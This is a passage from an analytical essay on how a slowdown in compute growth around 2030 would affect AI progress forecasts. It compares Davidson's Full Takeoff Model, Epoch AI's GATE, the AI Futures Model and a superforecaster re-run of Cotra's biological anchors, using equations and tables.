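If METR is right about the cause, compute is not the only constraint on software. Davidson takes the finding to rule out the strongest bottleneck theories, in which the slower-growing input determines the rate of progress and extra labour adds almost nothing. He still thinks it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, as labour keeps growing faster than the supply of chips for experiments. METR reported no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. In any case, METR was studying a company whose compute was still growing quickly.

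The table shows how long the milestone in the worked example takes to arrive after compute growth falls to 1.5x a year in 2030. Without a slowdown, the wait would be about 2.5 years. In the rows with labour, α is 0.67 and software improves 3x a year before the slowdown.

| What drives software progress | Growth of effective compute after 2030 (OOM a year) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own clock, 3x a year | 0.65 | 4.6 |
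| Its own clock, doubling every 2.5 years | 0.30 | 10 |
| Experiment compute only | 0.30 | 10 |
| Experiment compute, and staff growing 1.6x a year | 0.43 | 7 |
| The same, plus a one-off tenfold rise in research labour | 0.43 | 5 |
| Experiment compute, and research labour growing 10x a year | 1.12 | 2.7 |

If algorithms improve at a fixed rate from the slow end of Cotra's range, the wait is ten years, the same as in the Whitfill model. At that rate, algorithms contribute little even before compute slows, while in the Whitfill model their contribution becomes small only once compute slows.

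A single tenfold rise in research labour, about the size of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, shortens the wait by two years. It doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, because researchers work through the easier ideas sooner. To cancel the slowdown entirely, labour would have to grow about 12x every year, or about 30x with Tadepalli's weights. Anthropic may have come close to 12x over the past year. Sustaining that after 2030 would be harder, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. If the chip supply grows only 1.5x a year, most of the increase has to come from AI systems that are more capable or need less compute to run. The AI Futures Model can represent this case because it includes both experiment compute and automated research.

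Faster research before 2030 could matter more than what happens afterwards. If effective compute grew at twice its usual rate from the start of 2027, developers would gain an extra 3.5 OOM by 2030 and pass this milestone before the slowdown began. At 1.4 times the usual rate, the figure that includes other developers' models, they would gain only an extra 1.4 OOM. The remaining 1.6 OOM would take more than five years if software then slowed along with compute.

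## Models in which automation raises investment: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE calculate how fast compute grows after the current trend ends, which the forecasts in the earlier sections mostly take as given. In both models, AI takes over some of people's work, which speeds up research and enlarges the economy. Part of the gain pays for more compute, which lets AI take over more work. This loop can speed compute growth up again if automation is already far along when the slowdown begins, but the slowdown can last for many years if AI has automated very little.

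### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, divides all cognitive work into tasks and weights each one by what people earned from it in 2020. The calculation then moves forward in short time steps, and each step has four parts:

1. Multiply software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
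2. Convert that figure into the share of tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP (at 2020 efficiency) and all of them at 10³⁶.
3. Add AI's work to human work in hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services.
4. Use the results to update efficiency, spending and capital, and start again.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, only the labour supply and general productivity follow fixed paths. The model calculates capital, compute and automation from the previous time step.

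The four-OOM gap between 20% and 100% is very uncertain. Davidson estimated about five OOM from language models' scores on different benchmarks and about two from the link between brain size and IQ. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

Suppose AI automates a share x of tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers, so output rises by at least that factor. AI can also do far more of the automated work than people ever did, which helps until the human tasks become a bottleneck. With Davidson's guess about how tight that bottleneck is, the gain lies in this range:

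1/(1 − x) ≤ gain in output ≤ 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks raises output 1.25-fold to 2-fold, automating half raises it 2-fold to 8-fold, and automating three-quarters raises it 4-fold to 64-fold. The same formula gives the gain in research.

These gains assume that people change tasks instantly, which Davidson lists among the model's limitations. If nobody changed tasks, automating half of all tasks could raise output at most 4-fold instead of 8-fold. He thinks the assumption matters most where AI takes over entire jobs. If AI takes over only part of someone's job, that person is already in place to do the rest.

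Research then improves efficiency according to two rules:

growth of software efficiency = 1.25 × growth of cumulative software research

growth of computation per dollar = 5.2 × growth of cumulative hardware research

Davidson got the 5.2 by comparing growth in GPU price-performance from 2006 to 2022 (28% a year) with growth in cumulative spending on chip research (5.4% a year). For software, progress in image recognition suggested a multiplier of about 2.5, which he halved, following Cotra's cautious treatment of the same evidence.

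Hardware and software research can each speed up only so far. The hardware multiplier falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits. Software research needs computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow it, much as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

### The wake-up

Davidson assumes that companies, governments and investors underrate AI until it can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. After this "wake up", they raise spending about as fast as the industry can absorb it. The table gives the main growth rates in his full *Takeoff speeds report* as continuous rates, so 22% means 1.25x over a year and 75% means 2.1x.

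| Input | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | about 4% | 17% |
| Software research | about 20% | 25% |
| World spending on chips | 6%, if it follows chip industry revenue from 2012 to 2020 | 22% |
| Share of the world's chips used for the largest run | no growth after 2030 | 75%, until it reaches a limit |

(Davidson's summary also describes the last rate as 3x a year, but his total of 0.7 OOM a year for effective compute fits the lower figure.)

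He called these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chip production, he looked at how long factories take to build and munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. For hardware research, he looked at postwar American defence research, which grew 15% a year, and the recent research budgets of ASML and Nvidia, which grew 17% and 19%.

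The wake-up matters a great deal if compute growth slows in 2030. In Davidson's model, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's total computing power from 2030 until the wake-up. At the rates in the table, effective compute grows about 0.23 OOM a year before the wake-up, which is more than four years per OOM, and about 0.66 OOM a year just after it, or a year and a half per OOM.

The fast period ends when the largest run uses about 10% of the world's computing power, and growth then falls to about 0.4 OOM a year. World spending on chips can rise to 10% of world output, so a single run can cost about 1% of world output, roughly four times Cotra's fixed ceiling of 1% of American output. In Davidson's simulations, AI usually automates everything before spending gets that high.

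The ceiling on hardware research spending is less clear, because the full report sets it at 3% of world output (about $2.5 trillion a year) and the summary sets it at 1%. If spending grew 17% a year, it would reach the 3% ceiling in about 20 years and the 1% ceiling in about 15.

Hardware progress also responds slowly to the extra money because it depends on cumulative research spending. If annual spending starts growing 17% a year instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. Davidson thought this might be too pessimistic, since companies could respond to the wake-up with a single large jump in research spending.

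Davidson also acknowledged that the model leaves out investors' incentives. Its investors don't compare the cost of a training run with the profit it might bring, and spending speeds up because automation has crossed a threshold. Actual investors have moved sooner than in the model. Davidson estimated that automating 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. AI companies now earn far less than that, yet capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, but on Epoch AI's trend the cost passes that in 2027.

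An early wake-up would not remove the limits on supply. Davidson's growth rate for chips after the wake-up, 22% a year, is equivalent to 1.25x a year, the same rate Dean expected for chip production after 2027. If limited factory capacity rather than limited investment causes the slowdown, the wake-up can still give the largest training run a bigger share of the chips and pay for more research, but it can't make the number of chips grow much faster.

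### How much growth the loop can supply

With Davidson's best guesses, AI takes about 5 years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, compared with about 12 years without the feedback from automation. Some of the difference comes from economic growth. If automation raises growth in world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

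When Davidson drew the inputs from ranges, the median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029 and at least a 10% chance of 2100 or later. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045. Lowering the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moves the median date to 2033. A 2025 re-run with faster-growing inputs also gives much earlier dates.

Growth during a slowdown depends on how much the loop can supply without rising budgets. The next table shows how much effective compute the additional research from automation eventually produces. It assumes that each OOM of effective compute automates another 20% of tasks, and that automation raises research by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x).

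| Tasks automated | Increase in research | Gain from software (OOM) | Gain from hardware (OOM) | Total (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 1.25x | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20% to 40% | 1.33x | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 40% to 60% | 1.5x | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| 60% to 80% | 2x | 0.38 | 1.57 | 1.94 |

When the total is below 1, each order of magnitude of effective compute leads to less than one more, so the loop fades unless budgets keep growing. The loop can sustain itself once the total exceeds 1, which on these assumptions happens when AI has automated a little under half of all tasks.

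Davidson's estimates are similar. He found that once about 25% of tasks are automated, automation starts to matter for hardware and software compared with rising human investment. For spending on compute, the figure is about 45%. Both estimates leave out bottlenecks, and including them would raise both figures somewhat.

A late slowdown is probably harder to escape than the table suggests, because most of the gain comes from hardware. Each year's hardware research adds only about 5% to the cumulative total, so if annual research rose by a third, the total would take decades to reach a third more than it would otherwise have been. Replacing old chips with better ones would take longer still. If chips are already close to their physical limits, much of the hardware gain won't happen.

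Software responds faster but adds less. With the minimum boost, software alone is far from sustaining the loop anywhere in the range shown. With the maximum boost, the gains from software triple, but only the value in the last row exceeds 1.

Once AI does all of the software research, a slowdown in chip growth matters much less, because better software lets the same chips do more research. With a multiplier of 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Any multiplier above 1 produces this acceleration, and Davidson's range is 0.8 to 5. The calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which a chip shortage would restrict.

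The gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation also matters. If AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP to do everything and only slightly less to do anything useful, developers must achieve nearly all of the required growth in compute without help from automation. If the gap is wide, weaker AI starts speeding up research years earlier. Davidson concluded that full automation would probably come after 2060 only if the requirement is high and the gap is narrow.

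### GATE's planner

GATE replaces the wake-up with a decision-maker who works out how much investment is worthwhile. In *GATE*, this is a "social planner" who runs the whole world economy and tries to make the average household as well off as possible over all future time:

maximise ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which people discount the future (5% a year by default) and g is population growth. The exponent η, set at 1.45, makes an extra dollar worth less to a richer household.

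The planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. It also splits the available compute between training AI and running it. Output follows a standard formula:

output = effective labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

Effective labour combines people and AI workers. As in Davidson's model, tasks that only people can do hold back the total.

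GATE's planner knows exactly how much compute automation will take and that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Full automation makes everyone vastly richer, so giving up consumption now is well worth it. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. In *GATE*, Epoch AI described this result as unrealistic.

The planner's foresight explains only part of this. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, not just a company's profits, and does not have to persuade lenders. An optional setting reduces research investment to reflect the benefits that go to competitors and the public.

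GATE also lets users assume either that all workers move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which is the default, or that none ever move. If AI automates half of all tasks and its labour on them is unlimited, output rises about 3.1-fold in the first case and 2-fold in the second, before any new capital is added. *GATE* says the choice has only modest effects on the path of growth.

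### What slows the planner down

The planner can't turn $20 trillion into chips at the usual price. The faster it expands the stock of compute, the more each addition costs. Epoch AI gives default settings that reduce this rule to

spending = Q/(8H) × [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1]

Q is the stock of compute, H is how much compute a dollar buys at the normal price, and x is the amount added each year as a fraction of the stock. Because 30% of the stock wears out each year, x has to be 0.3 to keep Q constant. The table compares spending with what the same compute would cost at the normal price.

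| Growth of the compute stock | Cost relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| None (replacement only) | 2.3x |
| 1.5x a year | 5.8x |
| 2x a year | 10x |
| 3.3x a year | 21x |
| 5x a year | 35x |

GATE starts with $200 billion of annual spending on compute, which would make the stock of compute grow 2.2-fold in the first year. If the planner instead spent 100 times as much on chips, or $20 trillion, the stock would grow about 19-fold, making it less than nine times as large at the end of the year as it would be with $200 billion.

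These costs look too steep for ordinary conditions. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, yet buyers did not pay 21 times the normal price. At GATE's starting values, $200 billion buys only as much as $13 billion would at H100 prices. A steep penalty makes more sense for growth far above the current rate, when manufacturers would need new factories and lithography machines all at once. Epoch AI based its two-year adjustment time on factory construction, which takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years.

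Research can't easily make up for expensive chips. A tenfold increase in research spending raises the growth rate of hardware or software efficiency by only 38%. GATE also caps efficiency gains at five orders of magnitude for hardware and four for software. Growth has already slowed by half when efficiency is halfway to its cap in orders of magnitude.

The hardware maximum is probably about one order of magnitude too high for a fair comparison, because Epoch AI calculated it for 4-bit arithmetic but based the starting point on the H100's 16-bit speed. Correcting this would make little difference at first.

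GATE's heat limit, 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, is ten OOM above the starting stock, so it doesn't affect a slowdown around 2030.

The software maximum matters much sooner. By default, full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, and letting AI think for longer can replace up to 2.5 OOM of training, which leaves 10³⁴ for the training run. Software can contribute at most four OOM of that, so the run needs at least 10³⁰ actual operations. Training runs that grow 5x a year would reach that size around the start of 2030, but the supply forecasts imply that the largest run at the end of 2030 will be only about a fifth as large. On those forecasts, developers would have to scale up the rest of the way after compute growth had slowed.

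### Investors who have doubts

GATE's default planner keeps investing through an early slowdown, even during a long period of expensive chips and low returns, because its plan already accounts for the later gains from automation. Slower chip supply still delays full automation. Real investors might respond very differently to several years of disappointing returns.

An optional setting makes the planner less certain about how much AI can automate. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the planner starts with a 50% belief that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% belief that the limit is 80%, and a 20% belief that there is no limit. It therefore invests more cautiously than the default planner. Once AI has automated more than 50% of tasks, the planner drops the first possibility and splits its probability equally between the other two, which rise to 55% and 45%. Bayes' rule would give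 60% and 40%. Once AI passes 80%, the planner becomes certain that AI can automate every task.

In this setting, investors learn only when AI passes a threshold. A slowdown that begins when AI has automated 40% of tasks delays the evidence that would make them bolder, so cautious spending lasts longer. A slowdown that begins at 85% doesn't have this effect, because investors no longer have any doubts by then. The setting can't represent a loss of confidence, because investors learn nothing from a delay in reaching a threshold. It also can't represent excessive optimism, since AI always reaches the highest level investors thought possible.

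GATE has no exact solution, so a computer searches for the best plan by improving it a little at a time. For some settings the search goes wrong, so if the date jumps when a user tests a slowdown, the cause could be the search rather than the economics. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether it persists.

Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are conditional and are not its own forecasts. It trusts the general patterns more than the numbers, and it expects the model to predict poorly near full automation and beyond. GATE's headline results don't include a median date for full automation, only the finding that the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research.

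### Would a slowdown come early or late?

Both models link effective compute to automation, so they can be used to estimate how much AI could do when a slowdown begins. The table assumes that training compute grows 5x a year from GPT-4 until the slowdown. For Davidson's model, it again spreads the tasks evenly, at 20% per OOM.

| Model and software progress | Tasks AI could do at the start of 2028 | At the start of 2030 |
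|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 3x a year | 29% | 76% |
| Full Takeoff Model, doubling every 2.5 years | almost none | 5% |
| GATE, 3x a year | 41% | 76% |
| GATE, 1.7x a year (default) | 30% | 58% |

If software improves 3x a year, AI can already do about three-quarters of all tasks by the time compute growth slows in 2030, and automation would be adding a lot to research. Under Davidson's original assumption about software, the same slowdown comes just before the wake-up, and compute growth could stay near 0.23 OOM a year until AI crosses that threshold. If the slowdown comes in 2028, which is more likely given the supply forecasts, the feedback loop would help but probably couldn't sustain itself.

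With software improving 3x a year, GATE gives the higher figure for 2028, partly because it starts with about 10% of tasks already automated and lets extra thinking time substitute for training. Davidson's model catches up by 2030 because each OOM automates more tasks than in GATE. All of these figures depend on guesses about how much compute each task needs. If Davidson's gap were one OOM instead of four, AI could do less than 20% of tasks at the start of 2030 even with fast software progress, and compute growth would slow before automation had helped much.

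## The AI Futures Model: a slowing compute series with automated research

In the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, the forecaster supplies fixed curves for compute and human labour, and AI can speed up progress only by improving software. Unlike Davidson's model and GATE, it does not let automation raise spending on chips, so compute growth never recovers, however capable AI becomes. AI labour can still make up for part of the slowdown.

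### The compute and labour series

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the clearest numbers for the compute curve. In it, Thomas Kwa reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. His compute series grows 2.6x a year until 2029, which matches Epoch AI's near-term estimates. Growth then falls linearly from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. Kwa chose these later figures to approximate the AI Futures Project's own series, while the labour figures are his own assumption.

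| Year | Growth of compute | OOM a year | Growth of human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2029 | 2.6x | 0.41 | 2x |
| 2030 | 2x | 0.30 | 1.1x |
| 2035 | 1.87x | 0.27 | 1.1x |
| 2040 | 1.73x | 0.24 | 1.1x |
| 2050 | 1.46x | 0.17 | 1.1x |
| 2058 | 1.25x | 0.10 | 1.1x |

The AI Futures Model divides the leading company's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders, so all three grow at the rate in the second column.

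This slowdown is mild compared with the supply forecasts, which had growth at 1.5x to 1.7x a year by the end of this decade. In this series, growth doesn't fall to 1.7x until about 2041 or to 1.5x until about 2048. A single company can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, so this series is possible. But if the world's AI compute grew 1.7x a year through the 2030s, a company that started with 20% of it would need about 54% by 2040 to keep up.

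### From compute to an Automated Coder

The original version of the model uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute required for an Automated Coder (AC). It first converts the trend in horizons over time into a relationship between horizon and effective compute. The forecaster then guesses what horizon an AC would need, and the model extends the relationship to that horizon. Because the horizon depends on effective compute rather than on the date, horizons lengthen more slowly when compute growth slows.

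The requirement also sets the schedule for automating coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute and reaches 100% at the AC level. As that share rises, AI coders add to the human coding workforce.

Software then improves according to two equations, written here with the symbols used earlier for the model of Whitfill and colleagues:

growth rate of A = T × X / A^β

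X = [w × E^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute and β, here about 0.32, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other symbols are:

- X is the rate at which the company gets experiments done.
- L is coding labour, from people and AI together.
- w is the weight on compute.
- ρ is about −0.155, which makes compute and labour slight complements, so more of one is worth less when the other is scarce.
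- T is research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments.

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. If coders are plentiful, doubling experiment compute raises the rate of experiments by 57%. If compute is plentiful, doubling the number of coders raises it by 41%. Since ρ is negative, even infinite coding labour would speed up research only by a limited amount. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for this limit runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

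AI's research taste also improves with effective compute. This has little effect at first, because AI replaces only the researchers with the worst judgement, but it matters much more after the AC milestone, once AI chooses experiments better than most of the staff.

### Following one slowdown

Suppose compute grows 2.6x a year until 2030 and then follows the slower series. To isolate the effect of compute, suppose also that research taste stays constant and that coders are already so plentiful that only experiment compute limits research. In this simplified version, software improves by 0.86 OOM a year before the slowdown, and effective compute grows by 1.27 OOM a year.

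Training compute growth slows immediately, from 0.41 to 0.30 OOM a year. If software kept its old pace, an AC that needed 3 OOM more effective compute would arrive about three months late. But experiment compute also slows, which reduces software growth from 0.86 OOM a year to about 0.75 after one year and 0.66 after three. The total delay is about seven months.

| Effective compute still needed in 2030 | Wait at 2.6x a year | Wait on the slowing series | Delay |
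|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOM | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| 6 OOM | 4.7 years | 6.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 OOM | 7.9 years | 11.3 years | 3.4 years |

AI labour can shorten these delays if coders are still scarce. When compute and coding labour have equal weight, the annual growth factor of coding labour has to be about 1.4 times as high to make up for the lost growth in experiments in 2030, for example 2.8x instead of 2x.

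The supply of chips for running AI coders also grows more slowly, so the improvement has to come from better or more efficient AI. Efficiency gains have recently been large. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x. If efficiency kept improving at that pace and compute capacity grew only 2x a year, agent capacity would still grow about 3.5x a year.

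Even so, extra coders eventually run short of experiments to work on. In Kwa's simulations, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today if AI automates nearly all AI research by around 2030, but roughly as much as today if that takes until about 2035. Better research taste avoids this problem because it multiplies the value of every experiment. Improving taste by an extra 19% a year would restore the growth of research in the example above. Neither extra coders nor better taste replaces the missing training compute, so part of the delay remains.

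### Why the central date moved from 2027 to 2031

The AI Futures Project's earlier timelines model, released with its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, which is a stronger milestone than AC. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* says that a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would on average complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

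With median parameters, the old model put this milestone in January 2027. The new one, with the median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI research help before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
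| Experiment compute included as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The largest change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software growth permanently doubled. In the new model, ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up, so the same speedup raises software growth only temporarily. The old model also overestimated the contribution of AI systems partway to the milestone, and a programming error caused about half of that overestimate.

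The old model gave January 2027 under the assumption that time horizons would grow superexponentially, meaning each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. With plain exponential growth, it gave September 2028, which reduces the difference between the models to a little over three years.

The year of delay from slower inputs is only weak evidence about a slowdown after 2030, because the new date leaves just two years for such a slowdown to have an effect. Most of the delay probably comes from slower growth in the 2020s. For AI 2027, Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year. Over the five years to 2030, growth of 2.6x a year would leave the company with about a quarter of the compute it would have had at 3.4x.

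Adding experiment compute as an input to software research matters more for modelling a slowdown. In the old model, software progress depended only on labour, so a chip shortage would have slowed training but not software research.

Contributors to the 2025 timelines forecast made their own predictions, separate from the models' central dates, and gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 after allowing for factors outside their models. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario was close to the median its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when the team started writing.

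### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, for reasons that had little to do with compute. METR's newer data suggested that time horizons were doubling faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

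That requirement is a weak point of the model. Lifland originally estimated it at about 125 years, and it isn't obvious what a 125-year programming task would be. The assumed shape of the trend matters even more. METR found that changing how much easier each doubling is than the last could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that AC corresponds to 20x. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these numbers, AC arrives in spring 2028.

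Current uplift is hard to measure. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, while METR found only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030, when a compute slowdown would just be starting to matter.

The other new method uses revenue to estimate when AC will arrive. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn annually when it reached AC, and the model calculates the corresponding capability. A slowdown in data centre construction delays this arrival date too, because revenue in the model depends on capability rather than on the date.

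The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same compute series and the same rules for software progress, and the same people estimated the inputs. The developers tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own.

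The August version also simulates the leading company's training run. Previously, a better algorithm improved the company's best AI as soon as researchers found it. Now the company has to spend compute on training before it benefits, which makes the fastest improvements after AC less likely.

The developers did not update the compute and labour series, which date from December 2025. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own parameters for the first time in August, expects more capital spending on AI than the series imply. Recent spending supports his view. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At these rates, compute would grow faster than the 2.6x in Kwa's version even if chips stopped getting cheaper. But this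 is evidence about the next year or two, and only weak evidence about the 2030s.

### The current forecasts

The August revision made the group's forecasts slightly earlier overall, leaving Kokotajlo's median still close to mid-2028 and Lifland's close to mid-2030. Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model's output. He moved his forecast one month earlier because events have gone about 75% as fast as in AI 2027, a pace that would bring AC in mid-2027. Lifland places AC later than the model does, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors and a possible shortage of training data.

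Halstead gives a 60% chance of AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his parameters, the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident.

All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project made this condition explicit in August, after being unclear about it before. If governments deliberately slow AI down, milestones could arrive much later without contradicting the forecasts.

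### Why slower growth mostly affects the late tail

A slowdown that starts in 2030 can't change Kokotajlo's median, because he expects AC before then. In the simplified calculation above, it would delay AC by about three weeks if AC would otherwise arrive in mid-2030. The delay is much longer in simulations that reach AC late.

In those simulations, uncertainty about how much effective compute is required also spreads over more calendar time as growth slows. An extra order of magnitude takes about 0.8 years at the pre-2030 rate, about 1.3 years around 2040 and about 1.8 years around 2050. The AI Futures Project gave this as one reason its forecasts could become less certain if AI progress disappoints, along with the skewed shape of the distribution.

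Lifland's December 2025 forecast has a long tail of late dates. His median for AC was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The model's 90th percentile was 2062, and he moved his later to account for factors the model leaves out.

A late AC also means slower progress afterwards. One of the model's developers ran two tests that delayed AC to about the start of 2040. In one test he made successive doublings of the time horizon harder, and in the other he lengthened the current doubling time. In both, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrived about 4.2 years after AC, compared with 2.7 years under the original settings. The developer attributed most of the difference to slower compute growth around 2040, though the changes also affected how quickly AI coders became more efficient.

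### A tenfold cut is different from slower growth

In a slowdown, a developer keeps the chips it already has and adds new ones more gradually. A government that confiscated chips or limited their use would reduce the compute available to the developer. One analysis with a modified AI Futures Model estimates that a tenfold cut in a company's research compute makes AI progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This assumes the company cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and training runs equally.

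The analysis compares two cases. In both, compute and labour stop growing when AI reaches some milestone, but in the second, compute first falls to a tenth of its level. AI then takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone as in the first case. Compute doesn't grow in either case, so the factor of 6 doesn't measure the effect of slower compute growth.

The usual formula, which multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, handles such a cut badly. If the forecaster divides all past training compute by ten, the company's best AI instantly becomes less capable, although the company still has it. If the forecaster keeps past compute and cuts only new spending, each new algorithm improves the results of old training runs for free. The modified model avoids both errors by applying today's algorithms only to today's training:

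yearly gain in effective compute = training FLOP that year × algorithmic efficiency

Progress at first falls by the full factor of ten. It then partly recovers, because better algorithms make the remaining training compute more productive. Once it settles, the slowdown factor N for a k-fold cut is

N = k^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

Here ε is the percentage by which research falls when compute falls by 1%. With ε at 0.65 and β at 0.32, a tenfold cut gives N = 5.4, within the range of 5.2 to 6 from the simulations with median settings. N would be 4.5 if ideas never got harder to find, and it would approach 10 if they got harder extremely quickly, because the company could no longer compensate with better algorithms.

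The slowdown could be larger than estimated, because the modified model treats AI development as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes start again from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips. The slowdown is smaller, about 5 times, if the cut comes two years before AC.

In this model, a tenfold cut in compute delays a company by at most 2.4 years if compute then grows at 2.6x a year. The company regains its earlier compute level in that time and keeps the algorithms it found in the meantime. The delay from slower growth has no such limit. On the declining series, compute doesn't fall tenfold below the old trend until mid-2037, but the gap keeps widening after that, so each later milestone is delayed by more than the one before.

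### What the fixed series leaves out

Because compute follows a fixed curve, AI in this model never designs better chips, builds factories or makes the economy grow faster. The curve keeps slowing even in simulations where superintelligence arrives in the early 2030s. The revenue method similarly omits the effect of earnings on compute, so a company that earns ten times as much buys no more chips than the curve allows.

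These omissions probably matter little for the AC date, because chip factories take years to build and most of the help from AI would come late in the period before AC. They matter much more after AC. Halstead thinks that if the model included automated hardware research, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from AC to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He therefore caps that interval at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. Partly for the same reason, Lifland's December 2025 estimate of the probability of superintelligence within three years of AC was 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

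The model also has no separate term for training data and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. If good data becomes scarce, progress could slow even if compute grows as the model assumes. Lifland expects that including data would make his timelines slightly longer.

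## How far forecast dates move when the growth assumptions change

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, tested how much the growth assumptions in Cotra's biological anchors model affect its forecast dates. It kept her estimates of how much compute transformative AI (TAI) requires, replaced her growth rates with those of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events), and compared the resulting dates.

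### Slower growth in Cotra's model

The new inputs come from a tournament the institute held between June and October 2022. Eighty superforecasters took part, and 31 or 32 of them answered each question that matched one of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar, who worked with the institute to write up the comparison, inferred the doubling times from the median forecasts for 2024 and later years.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
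|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement, through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about software, and the tournament's software question was about image recognition rather than AI in general.

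| Inputs | Enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
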